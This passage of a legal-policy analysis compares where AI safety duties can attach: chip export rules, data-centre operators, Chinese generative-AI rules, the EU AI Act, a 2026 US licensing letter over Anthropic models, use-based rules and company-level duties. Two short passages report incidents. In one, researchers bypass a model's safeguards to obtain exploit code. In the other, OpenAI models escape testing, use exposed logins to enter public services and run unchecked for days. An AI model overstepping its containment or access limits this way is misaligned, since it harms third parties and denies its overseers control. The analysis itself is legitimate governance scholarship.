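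"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs roughly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 16,000. The threshold is therefore about 750 such chips. Data centres that share their work over a network count as one.

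Suppose a Malaysian company runs a data centre with 5,000 of these chips and has no other Chinese customers.

| Customer | Chips rented | Does the remote-access rule require a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore subsidiary of a company in Shenzhen | 1,000 | Yes |
| The same subsidiary | 500 | No |
| Company in Texas with no foreign parent | 1,000 | No |
| Shenzhen retailer, for product recommendations only | 1,000 | No, because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems |

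The chips, the building and even the model could be identical in all four rows. American law reaches a data centre in Malaysia because the rule applies to the hardware, but whether a licence is needed depends on who the customer is. The subsidiary's Singaporean address makes no difference, because the rule classifies it by its parent.

The Malaysian company therefore has to find out who owns its customers. The bureau expects "robust due diligence" from data centres, including on indirect ownership. The duty continues after the chips arrive. If the data centre buys its chips for Malaysian banks and later begins renting a thousand of them to the Shenzhen group, it needs a licence then. If it was already serving the group when the bureau published the rule, it has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". Officials decide applications case by case.

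A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the eventual customer is, because the bureau sees a high risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt from this part if the bureau receives the required reports. The invented company could therefore equip its own servers in Singapore without a licence, but a Singaporean competitor would need one for the same chips. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion rule, including its entry on model weights.

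American officials cannot enter a Malaysian data centre without permission, so enforcement relies mostly on the operator's need for more chips. That gives them strong leverage while American technology is ahead and operators have to replace their equipment every few years, but the leverage will weaken if Chinese chips become good enough. Lawyers may also contest parts of the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier data centre deals "significant but contestable".

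As a safety measure the rule covers little. It applies regardless of which model runs on the chips, whether the model has filters or whether anyone has tested it. A company in Texas could use the same Malaysian building to run a model with every safeguard removed. The rule is meant to restrict large-scale computing by companies from rival states, and its threshold reflects this, so it does little to restrict a single dangerous job. At the efficiency assumed for the invented company's training run, 750 chips would need more than a year to perform 10^25 operations, but only about 11 minutes for the earlier example of 10,000 long attempts at a single problem by a model with 100 billion parameters.

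Its structure would still be useful in a safety law. The duty applies to an identifiable operator, requires that operator to know its customers, and continues to apply when the hardware is put to a different use. A safety statute could keep these features and replace the question about headquarters with questions about the model, such as whether it is above a compute threshold and whether its developer has assessed it.

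### Singapore, a home computer and a haven

In the invented case, Singapore could require the operator to keep records, appoint someone who can shut the servers down at any hour, and refuse to run an unassessed model. These duties would apply before the attack, and the operator could carry them out. They would help with misuse if the operator acted on a warning about the account, and with loss of control if the model was running on the operator's servers.

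But the company could avoid the duties without moving any chips, by sending its traffic to Australia, where it already has a copy of the model. The owner of the building is easy to regulate because the hardware stays in place, but the developer can rent in another building. If Singapore's rules were much stricter than its neighbours', their main effect might be to send the work abroad. Under moderate duties, a company would probably stay, since it has other reasons to do so, including short delays for its customers and contracts it has already signed.

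Singapore's rules would also do little for Japan if no other country had similar ones, because someone planning an attack needs only one data centre that will serve the request. Rules based on market access are better in this respect, because a large market's rules can lead a developer to improve its model for everyone.

#### A computer at home

The trillion-parameter model is too big for an ordinary computer. The smaller student model from the earlier example has 100 billion parameters. Models are commonly shrunk by storing each parameter in half a byte, which would bring the student to 50 gigabytes, small enough for the memory of an expensive desktop computer. If the company published the student's weights, the user in Brazil could run it offline.

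The operator would then be the user, so the law would require potential attackers to keep records on themselves. Ansari accepts that no shared system exists for monitoring such use, and suggests falling back on controls in the chips. That may be realistic for large data centre chips, but for home computers it would mean building a regulator's controls into machines that hundreds of millions of people own, to stop a handful of attackers. Even a government willing to try would have to wait years for people to replace their old machines. As with harmful modification, the duty would have to apply before the model is published.

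#### A state that asks no questions

Suppose a small country with cheap electricity invites data centres and promises never to inspect them or ask who their customers are. It has the clearest legal right to regulate the machines but chooses not to. A hosting company there could run stolen or modified models for anyone who paid.

Other states would have to restrict the haven's access to what it needs from abroad, such as chips, network connections and paying customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security threatens import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system for countries that tolerate evasion of its November rule. The threat is credible, because a data centre without a supply of chips soon falls behind. But the rule concerns companies from China and other embargoed countries, so a haven that ran unsafe models only for customers from elsewhere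 would not violate it.

Ansari considers an international agreement the natural way to watch inference across borders, because the participating states can together see flows that none can see alone. They could also agree to supply chips only to countries that supervise their data centres. That would put pressure on a haven that hosts private companies, but it would not stop a powerful state that makes its own chips, which is the case where none of the twenty mechanisms is adequate.

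A haven is less attractive to a well-known developer than it looks, because the hypothetical company would still have its duties under SB 53 wherever it put its servers. Havens most benefit people who are not bound by such a statute, especially thieves.

### Whether to monitor requests

A rule about training affects a few companies, but monitoring inference can affect everyone who uses a model. People ask models about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. Ansari compares the legal position more to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and says it is unsettled whether privacy laws, including the EU's, would allow monitoring as close as enforcement might require.

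The privacy objection is more serious if the operator has to record the text of requests than if it only has to record customers' names and how much computing they use. Providers already keep names and usage for billing, so a duty to preserve those records, and to show them to officials who have a specific reason to ask, takes little privacy from anyone.

Screening every request would also work poorly. Suppose people send a model a billion requests a day, ten of which come from someone planning a mass killing, and a filter catches all ten but wrongly flags one harmless request in 10,000. Officials would receive about 100,000 private conversations a day, nearly all from harmless users such as students, novelists and nurses. They could not investigate them all, and people with innocent questions about poisons or viruses would learn not to ask them.

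The counterargument is that companies already examine users' requests. OpenAI, for instance, keeps logs for 30 days by default to detect abuse, though some customers can have their content excluded. A ban on examining requests would remove the best protection against misuse of a hosted model. The developer's filters can refuse a request within seconds without telling any official who sent it, and its staff can review the few cases that seem serious before deciding whether to call the police.

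The developer is better placed than the data centre's owner to carry duties about what a request contains, because it has to process the text anyway and understands what its model can do. The owner can identify customers, record their usage and disconnect them when a court or regulator orders it, without reading their requests. Hardware that confirms which model is running without revealing the request would also let the owner check that a customer is running an assessed model. Ansari expects this to be possible within two or three years, but no legal framework for requiring it exists yet.

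## The user as the anchor

Most of the requests that a developer screens come from a person, and a law can attach duties to facts about that person. The duties can depend on where the user is, as they do under China's rules for services offered to the Chinese public. They can depend on who the user is, as when the United States tried in June 2026 to keep foreigners from accessing two of Anthropic's models. They can also depend on what the user does, as when criminal law punishes anyone who releases a dangerous virus.

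Rules that regulate use can depend on the user's location, nationality or conduct, and this affects both which country makes the rule and who bears the duty. Suppose the user in Brazil is a Canadian citizen. A rule about location would come from Brazil, a rule about nationality from any country that restricts Canadians' access, and a rule about conduct from Brazil, Canada or Japan. Rules about location and nationality usually put the duty on the company, which has to turn some people away, while rules about conduct put it mainly on the user.

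### Where the user is

Seven Chinese government departments issued the country's main rules on chatbots and image generators in July 2023, and the rules took effect on 15 August. Article 2, as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), covers anyone who uses generative AI to provide content services "to the public" in mainland China. It excludes companies, universities and other organizations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there.

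The regulators made this exclusion explicit after public comment on an April draft. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *平衡与发展*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, welcomed the change because it greatly lightened the burden on developers during research. It also reassured companies that wanted to use a model only for their own office work.

A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, a company offering its own model files with the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), while a company that builds an app on someone else's filed model registers with the CAC's local branch. The app must then display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

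The register is growing quickly. At the end of 2025 it held 748 filed services and 435 registered apps, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 it held 1,245 services and 955 apps, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The regulator therefore accepted 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025.

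Three of the newest filings are for services that run on the user's own phone. A rule based on server location would be hard to apply to these services because the phone acts as the server. The Chinese rule avoids this problem because it depends only on whether someone is offering the service to people in China.

App stores do some of the enforcement. Xie and Zhao (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, report that a leading store removed almost 100 ChatGPT-related apps on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the rules took effect. The store cited earlier rules on synthetic media. In November 2026 Apple added a page where developers can submit declarations about generative AI in apps for mainland China, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026). Stores are useful to a regulator because there are few of them and their operators want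 to stay in business. Even so, many products get past them. In the first phase of a clean-up campaign in 2026, the CAC acted against more than 14,000 AI products, according to the July issue of *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree.

The rules also cover services provided from abroad. If a foreign service does not comply, Article 20 requires the CAC to have other agencies take "technical measures", which in practice can mean blocking it. Russia used the same power against LinkedIn. In both countries, a foreign company that can do without local users can ignore the rules.

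Some of the duties concern earlier stages of a model's life. Providers must train with lawful data and base models, and inspectors can ask them to explain where the training data came from and how the algorithm works. But a company has these duties only if it is a provider, much as the EU's AI Act requires companies that enter the European market to have a copyright policy.

#### What this leaves out

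China designed the rules mainly to control content. Zou and Zhang describe them as aimed at the risks of public-facing services, particularly the safety of the information those services produce. It makes sense for such rules to start from the audience, because a government worried about what its citizens read has little reason to regulate a model that none of them can use.

For catastrophic risk, however, anchoring duties to the user leaves gaps. A Chinese developer's internal model is outside the rules even if it is capable enough to escape. A service that runs in Shanghai but accepts only foreign customers also seems to be outside them. The export controls that China proposed in October 2026 would not cover that service either, because the draft leaves out access through a website or programming interface. If neither the rules nor the draft changes, a Chinese company could give users in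 Brazil access to a model that it had never assessed for public use in China.

Most of the Chinese rules that followed in 2026 keep the user as the anchor. Rules on chatbots that simulate a personality and form a continuing emotional relationship took effect on 15 July and apply to services offered to the public in China (Jiang 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). The draft rules on digital avatars that DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* describes would also apply to services offered to the public in China.

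Two other changes suggest a broader approach. Since 1 January 2026 the Cybersecurity Law has contained a general clause under which the government will strengthen AI risk monitoring and safety oversight, but the clause gives companies no specific duty. Measures issued in March require organisations whose AI activities may pose ethical risks to set up ethics committees and review those activities. According to Latham & Watkins, certain high-risk activities affecting human behaviour, emotions or health also need expert review. Because these measures attach to the activity, they could apply in a laboratory before anyone outside has used the model. However, the listed concerns relate more to psychology than to weapons. China's planning agency said in July that it would speed up work on a general AI law, which could fill this gap.

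### Where somebody uses the output

Under Article 2(1)(c), the EU's AI Act covers providers and deployers of AI systems in other countries if somebody uses the system's output in the Union, even if the person operating the system is never in Europe.

The Act's preamble explains the rule's purpose. Suppose a bank in Lisbon sends job applications to a contractor in São Paulo, who ranks them with a system never sold in Europe and sends back a list. Without the rule, the bank could benefit from the system while everyone involved avoided the Act. The Chinese rules would probably not cover the equivalent arrangement with a bank in Shanghai, because the contractor would be serving one business rather than the public.

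The article does not specify whether anyone has to intend the output to reach Europe, but the preamble refers to output that is "intended to be used" there. If intent is not required, the user in Brazil could bring the Californian company within the Act by forwarding an answer to someone in Portugal. Svantesson's example of computer-generated sounds that turn up in European music software raises the same problem. A court would probably, and sensibly, read the article in light of the preamble, but a preamble cannot override the text it introduces.

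Under either reading, the rule does little to address catastrophic risk. It covers AI systems, while the Act's duties on systemic risk fall on model providers and depend on placing a model on the market. A foreign company whose output reaches Europe might therefore have duties covering its hiring software but none covering the risk that its model helps someone build biological weapons.

Timing is also a problem. If the user in Brazil followed the model's instructions to grow a pathogen and then released it in Lisbon, lawyers could argue about whether the output was used in Brazil, where the user read it, or in Portugal, but only after the release. The rule works for the bank's contractor because its contract with the bank specifies where the results will go.

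#### Finding out where the user is

A rule based on the user's location needs a way to establish where the user is. Providers can use internet addresses, telephone numbers and payment cards, which correctly locate most people. But someone who wants to appear to be elsewhere can rent a connection in another country for a few dollars a month. This is a serious problem for a rule meant to stop a single attacker, but it hardly matters for one meant to govern a market, because companies and ordinary customers mostly have no reason to fake their location.

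A company cannot easily avoid duties based on its users' location, because it cannot move its customers. But these duties cover the wrong users. If Japan copied the Chinese rules, the company would owe Japan duties only for the service it offered in Japan, and the attacker would be using the service in Brazil.

### Who the user is

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

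At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, quotes its central requirement: Anthropic needed an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick also threatened civil and criminal penalties.

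The two sides disagreed about why this was necessary. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that weaker models already on sale could find them too. In Anthropic's own later tests, even its small Haiku 4.5 model could reproduce the exploit. The government published no evidence against those results.

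#### Who needed a licence

Under American export rules, a "foreign person" is someone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or an organisation that is not incorporated in the United States. The letter also covered exports to any destination, so it combined nationality with location. If using the model over the internet counts as receiving an export, the result was roughly this:

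| User | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| American citizen in Texas | No |
| Japanese citizen in California with permanent residence | No |
| Japanese citizen in California on a work visa | Yes |
| American citizen in Berlin | Apparently yes, because the model would be leaving the country |
| Brazilian citizen in São Paulo | Yes |

The third row depends on the deemed export doctrine, which treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The letter therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in America. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warned that such a control could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. He thought it would also make it very hard for American laboratories to keep the foreign staff they depend on in the longer run.

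#### Whether the letter was lawful

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for something and takes effect at once, without public consultation. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chip technology to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it applied to every foreigner in the world.

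Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

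The main objection is that using a model is not an export. A company makes a deemed export only when it releases technology or source code. A person who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer and never sees the weights, the architecture or the code. Mayer Brown points out that the department had taken this view of cloud software in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had it.

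Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers one response the department might make, that giving foreign laboratories access to a model amounts to giving them the technology because they can copy much of its ability by distillation. But the export rules do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though an engineer can laboriously work out the source code from it. It is therefore hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model an export.

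Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a cyber weapon might itself count as technology. That would justify controlling particular answers. But the letter covered whole models, which also write poems and tax advice. To defend a ban that broad, the department would have had to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

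The military intelligence ground has a different problem, which is that the regulation concerns a short list of countries but the letter covered Canadians. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, also asked whether the department had completed the interagency consultation and public notice that the 2018 Act requires for controls on emerging technology, and whether officials had tested any other company's model against the same standard.

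These objections are strong for ordinary users but much weaker for employees who handle the weights, since a file of weights is clearly something a person can export. No court decided the matter. Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that no existing export category covered access to a model in the cloud. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that the company dropped the case after the government lifted the order. The remote-access rule of November 2026 avoids most of the difficulty by controlling the chips, which are plainly exports.

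#### Checking nationality at scale

Anthropic turned off both models for everyone on the evening the letter arrived. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An order aimed at foreigners therefore also cut off Americans, including those using the models to defend their own systems.

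With more notice, the company could have built a check, but a poor one. Suppose a model has 200 million users, of whom 50 million are Americans or permanent residents, and the company inspects a document from each user with 99% accuracy. It would wrongly admit 1.5 million foreigners and turn away half a million entitled users. A passport alone would not be enough either, because a Japanese citizen's access depends on their American immigration status, which can change.

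Requests often come from software, so the developer has no person to ask. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that compliance would extend beyond people who log in directly, to other companies' internal tools, automated agents and any software that passes requests to the model. If a sales program in Ohio sent a request on behalf of an employee in Poland, Anthropic would see an American company's account. Each customer would have to check its own staff and contractors, and the developer would have to trust the result.

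Even a perfect nationality check would select the wrong people. A foreign intelligence service can recruit an American or buy an American's account, and some attackers are American. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, came from an American scientist at an Army laboratory. Nationality is some evidence of which government might direct a person, but very little evidence of whether that person wants to cause a catastrophe.

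The government followed this logic when it retreated. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that no licence was needed to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. According to Mayer Brown, the letter also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees but did not mention Fable 5. A Polish engineer at a listed company could now use Mythos 5, the more dangerous version of the model, while an unlisted Canadian firm could not use Fable 5, the safer one. The new test was at least practical, because Anthropic can properly check a list of organisations and each organisation can answer for its employees.

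The department withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, and both models returned the next day. By then Anthropic had promised officials earlier access to future models. It had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Although the dispute began over users' nationality, the classifier limits what any user can make Fable 5 do.

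Identity could still be useful in a safety law if the law used it to grant access to a few people rather than to exclude most of the world. A developer could offer a model's full virology abilities only to laboratories that had shown who they were and why they needed access, and give everyone else a version that refuses such requests. There would be few enough checks to do them well, and a mistake about an ordinary user would deprive that person of only one unusual feature. This would help against misuse of a hosted model. It would not help against a thief who had the weights, who could use them without applying for access, or against an escaped model, which has no nationality to check.

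### What the user does

Many opponents of rules on models say the law should instead regulate what people do with them. There are three main arguments for this view, and lawyers in the United States discuss the constitutional one most.

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the State Department told him that he needed an arms export licence. A federal appeals panel held in 1999 that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on speech, because programmers use source code to express ideas. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the judges ruled again. But the case left a lasting suspicion of any scheme that requires official permission to publish software. A law that punished harmful use would not raise this problem, because the right to free speech does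 not cover acts such as attacking a power station.

The second argument is that files are easy to copy. Once a capable model is public, a licence requirement binds the companies that would have been careful anyway, while everyone else already has the file. Punishing harmful use remains possible however many copies exist.

The third argument is that harm arises when a model is used, not while it sits on a disk. The same model can write a bedtime story or help with a burglary. If the law bases duties on how a model is used, it can impose heavy duties on a hospital and none on a parent who wants a bedtime story. It also doesn't need a compute threshold that will be out of date in two years. Wang and colleagues make a version of this argument when they recommend regulating use cases, though they also want duties at other points.

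#### How far these arguments go

The constitutional argument is weaker for weights than for source code, because the judges in Bernstein's case stressed that people read source code, and nobody reads a trillion parameters. Courts have also been willing to consider restraints on publication when the danger was great enough. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, an American magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped its case six months later, after others had published similar material, so this example also supports the point about copying.

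The argument is about permission to publish. A duty to test a model, guard it or report an accident leaves the developer free to speak. A law that let an official block a release for vague reasons would be much more vulnerable to this argument, and the June directive shows how quickly an official can use a broad power without explaining why. Legion's complaint raised the related point that a statute protecting "informational materials" from sanctions might cover the model and its answers. That question also remains open.

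The ease of copying is a good reason not to rely on controls after publication, but it doesn't justify doing nothing before publication, when only one party holds the file.

The argument for placing legal duties on the user is that harm arises in use. This is true of most harms, and the argument is persuasive for most of them. A bank that uses a model to reject loan applicants will respond to a rule about lending because it can be found and has a licence and money to lose. Whether an attacker will respond to a rule against attacks depends on whether they expect to be punished.

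#### Attackers who have nothing to fear

Punishment deters people when the penalty, multiplied by the chance of suffering it, outweighs what they hope to gain. If one offender in ten is caught, offenders must dislike the penalty more than ten times as much as they value the gain. A gang that plans to extort money from hospitals may make a similar calculation, because its members want to stay alive and spend the money. The law can affect them unless they live under a government that protects them.

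Neither a longer sentence nor a better police force will deter someone who expects to die in the attack. Someone who expects never to be identified has little reason to fear even a severe penalty, and with a pathogen that expectation can be reasonable. The FBI took nearly seven years to settle on its suspect in the anthrax letters case, and he killed himself before prosecutors could charge him.

Deterrence failures matter more when the potential harm is greater. A city can tolerate the burglaries if deterrence fails for one burglar in a hundred. But if a rule against mass killing deterred 99 of 100 people capable of it, the remaining person might still kill thousands.

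Criminal law can act earlier by punishing preparation. Police can arrest someone who is buying equipment for a biological weapon, and the threat of prison may deter a friend from renting the laboratory. But the earlier the offence begins, the harder it is to tell the attacker from everyone else. If asking a model about viruses were an offence, the law would mostly catch students and nurses. The model would already have helped by the time someone committed an offence that began with buying the equipment.

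#### Making the company respond to the user's conduct

A user's conduct can also trigger a duty for someone else. Under Article 14 of China's Interim Measures, a provider that discovers a user engaging in illegal activity through its service must act, for example by warning the user, limiting functions or closing the account. It must also keep the records and report the matter to the authorities.

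This solves part of the deterrence problem, because the company has money and a reputation to protect even if the attacker expects to lose everything. The company can also act during the planning, which may take months. A safety statute could use the same structure for a narrow list of conduct, such as persistent attempts to obtain help with a biological weapon, without adopting the Chinese definition of illegal content, which includes harming the nation's image.

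However, the duty begins only when the provider discovers something. A company that looked less carefully would discover less and have fewer duties, so the law would have to require some monitoring. The duty also works only for a hosted model, because nobody is watching the programmer in Brazil who retrains a downloaded copy at home.

#### When nobody has done anything wrong

Loss of control is the hardest case for a rule about user conduct. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the closest thing to a user was a team of testers doing their jobs, and they had not asked the models to attack another company.

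*AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), a column published by the Office of Rep. Lieu, says AI models operated unchecked on the internet for four days, used exposed logins to get into at least four public services, and targeted a customer of another AI company. Criminal law has no way to punish the models, and the people testing them seem to have lacked the necessary intent.

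Defenders of use-based rules could answer that running the test was itself a use, and that the law could punish people who test dangerous models carelessly. That rule is reasonable, but to apply it, a court would have to ask whether the model was powerful enough to need containment, how the company had isolated it, and who had approved removing the safeguards. These questions concern the developer and its model, and the answers don't depend on whether the model ever had a customer.

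## Duties on the company, and duties divided among stages

A court deciding whether OpenAI tested its models carelessly would want to know who could remove safeguards, who watched the logs and who could stop the test. A law could regulate these arrangements directly by placing duties on the company as a whole, whatever stage its models have reached. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes such duties for the largest developers.

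### The case for regulating the developer

They start from the view that "a model" is a poor unit for the law to work with. Suppose the invented company's next training run fails partway and the company restarts it from a saved copy. The run performs 1.05 × 10^26 operations in all, but 0.1 × 10^26 of these contribute nothing to the finished model. The model exceeds California's threshold only if the wasted operations count. Two states with the same threshold could give different answers, and companies could plan their runs to stay just under it. A law that defined models by their dangerous abilities would avoid this problem, but it would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities.

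Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to dangers that do not come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a secret training method, which a foreign government then uses to build its own models. An employee might sabotage the security systems. Or a company might have one model that is a very capable agent but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker model that has that knowledge. Each could look safe when tested alone, but using them together might not be safe.

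One argument for placing duties on the company is that AI developers resemble banks. American law mostly regulates medicines product by product, because a drug takes years to develop and rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Much financial regulation applies to the firm, because products change quickly and a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. AI development is more like banking, because a developer can make a hosted model dangerous by connecting it to new tools or weakening a filter, without any new training.

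The comparison with finance supports continuous supervision better than it supports regulating only big firms. Even a small bank needs a charter before it takes its first deposit. Risk can also build up in a part of a financial group that supervisors neglect. The insurer AIG nearly collapsed in 2008 because of derivatives sold by a subsidiary that state insurance regulators did not supervise.

As an example of a trigger, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They think five to ten American firms work at the frontier, and that legislators can track these firms more easily than their models. A covered company might have to report at regular intervals, and before major decisions, on any new dangerous abilities in the models it is training,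 storing or using. This would help with internal models that change daily, because nobody would have to decide whether recent changes had produced a "new" model. Someone would still have to determine which decisions are major.

### Revenue, spending and registration

California's SB 53 applies to a company that trains a large enough model, but some of its duties concern how the company is run, such as its internal governance. The heavier duties depend on the $500 million revenue test, which New York and Illinois also use, according to KPMG.

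A company's revenue is a fair guide to whether it can afford to comply, but a poor guide to whether its models are dangerous. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July, relies more on spending. A June draft had kept the $500 million revenue test, according to ArcaMax. The July bill defines a large developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The developer and its affiliates must also have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI over the past 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the revenue and spending figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

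The tests give different results for the following companies. The first three have each trained a model above 10^26 operations.

| Company | Large under SB 53? | Large under the FRONTIER Act? | Covered by the $1 billion trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up that spent $2 billion of investors' money last year and sells nothing | No | No | Yes |
| Laboratory with yearly revenue of $300 million and yearly AI spending of $600 million | No | Yes | No |
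| Established developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion and yearly AI spending of $15 billion | Yes | Yes (very large) | Yes |
| Ten-person firm that spent $15 million distilling a capable model | No | No | No |

The result for the start-up is the most worrying. Because it sells nothing, its main risks are theft of its model and loss of control during internal use. But SB 53 requires a security framework and summaries of internal risk only from large developers, so a start-up with no revenue owes neither. The bill's $50 million revenue condition has the same effect and should be removed.

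New York and Illinois add registration. In New York, large developers must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. In Illinois, as KPMG reports, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current statement on file, and the state publishes a list of those who have filed. Registration doesn't make a model safer by itself, but it helps officials know whom to question, and they can prove that a developer is missing from the list much more easily than that its risk assessment was careless. Cloud companies could also check the list before renting out thousands of chips.

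New York's law still depends on where a model is. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that SB 53 has no equivalent limit and that its drafters meant it to have effects beyond California's borders. The New York limit fits awkwardly with duties on a whole company. If the invented company ran one model in Manhattan, it would have to publish a framework describing how managers in California govern their work. The duty would end if the company moved that model to New Jersey and blocked New Yorkers from using it, even though its management had not changed.

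### Where a duty on the company fails

None of the tests in the table covers the ten-person firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier and admit that they "do not have any very good answer". They suggest a separate regime if only a manageable number of smaller firms have such models, and investment in defences if the number is larger. They are right that the biggest developers would need supervision even then, because new dangers will probably appear in their models first. But under a law that relied on size alone, regulators could do nothing about the small firm until a new statute was passed. The European Commission's power to designate a model below its compute threshold is a better safeguard.

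A foreign developer with no local presence can meet any of the tests and still ignore the resulting duties. If a New Yorker runs Kimi K3 on a server in Manhattan, the model is arguably "operating" in New York, so its developer, Moonshot, could owe duties there if it met the compute and revenue tests. New York officials would have trouble establishing Moonshot's revenue, because it is a private Chinese company. They could ban Moonshot from the local market but could not recall the weights.

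Regulating the company can do more to prevent theft than a duty limited to the weights, because it can also cover secret training methods. But like a training rule, it puts no duty on the thief.

A developer might also reorganise to avoid its duties. It could train models in one subsidiary, store the weights in another and sell access through a third, so that none of them spends $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, for example under banking law's tests of common control, and that this would be obvious in an industry with so few firms. Their reply is mostly convincing, but the drafting has to be careful. The FRONTIER Act counts affiliates, but it defines them as companies that control one another "through an intermediary". Read literally, that leaves out a subsidiary the parent owns directly.

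Changes that leave no common owner are harder to deal with. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection and paid to license its models, but did not buy the company. If Inflection had owed safety duties as a company, those duties would have stayed with it after most of the people who understood its models had left. Bankruptcy is worse, because the developer's staff leave, its creditors sell what they can, and its weights may be among the most valuable things left. A duty on whoever controls the weights would pass to the buyer, while a duty based on research spending might not.

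### How aviation divides the work

Duties could instead be divided by stage, with each falling on whoever is responsible for that stage. Civil aviation has divided duties this way for decades under the Chicago Convention of 1944 and its annexes. Suppose an airliner designed in France and registered in Ireland flies for a Brazilian airline and crashes in Japan.

| State | Main duty |
|---|---|
| Design: France, acting through the EU's aviation agency | Approve the design and issue corrections when someone finds a fault |
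| Registry: Ireland | Certify that this particular aircraft is fit to fly and see that it stays so |
| Operator: Brazil | License the airline and supervise its crews and procedures |
| Accident: Japan | Lead the investigation, in which the other states may take part |

Aviation law also requires these parties to keep one another informed. The airline reports faults to the manufacturer, and the state of design sends safety corrections to the states where aircraft of that type are registered. If a leased aircraft spends years abroad, the state of registry can agree to transfer some of its duties to the operator's state, so that nearby officials do the checking.

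This exchange of information would carry over well to models. The law could require a cloud company in Singapore that discovered a way around a model's safeguards to tell the developer, and require the developer to warn every other company hosting the model. The division of labour would also carry over, and would resemble Buytaert's proposal for open models, except that cloud companies would also be responsible for their customers and for shutting a model down.

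Aircraft registration has no good equivalent for AI models. An aircraft is a single object with a number on its tail, and the convention forbids registering it in two states at once. A model's weights can exist in many places, and any new copy would be unregistered. A register of copies would work for a developer that keeps its weights private, but it would be useless once the weights were published.

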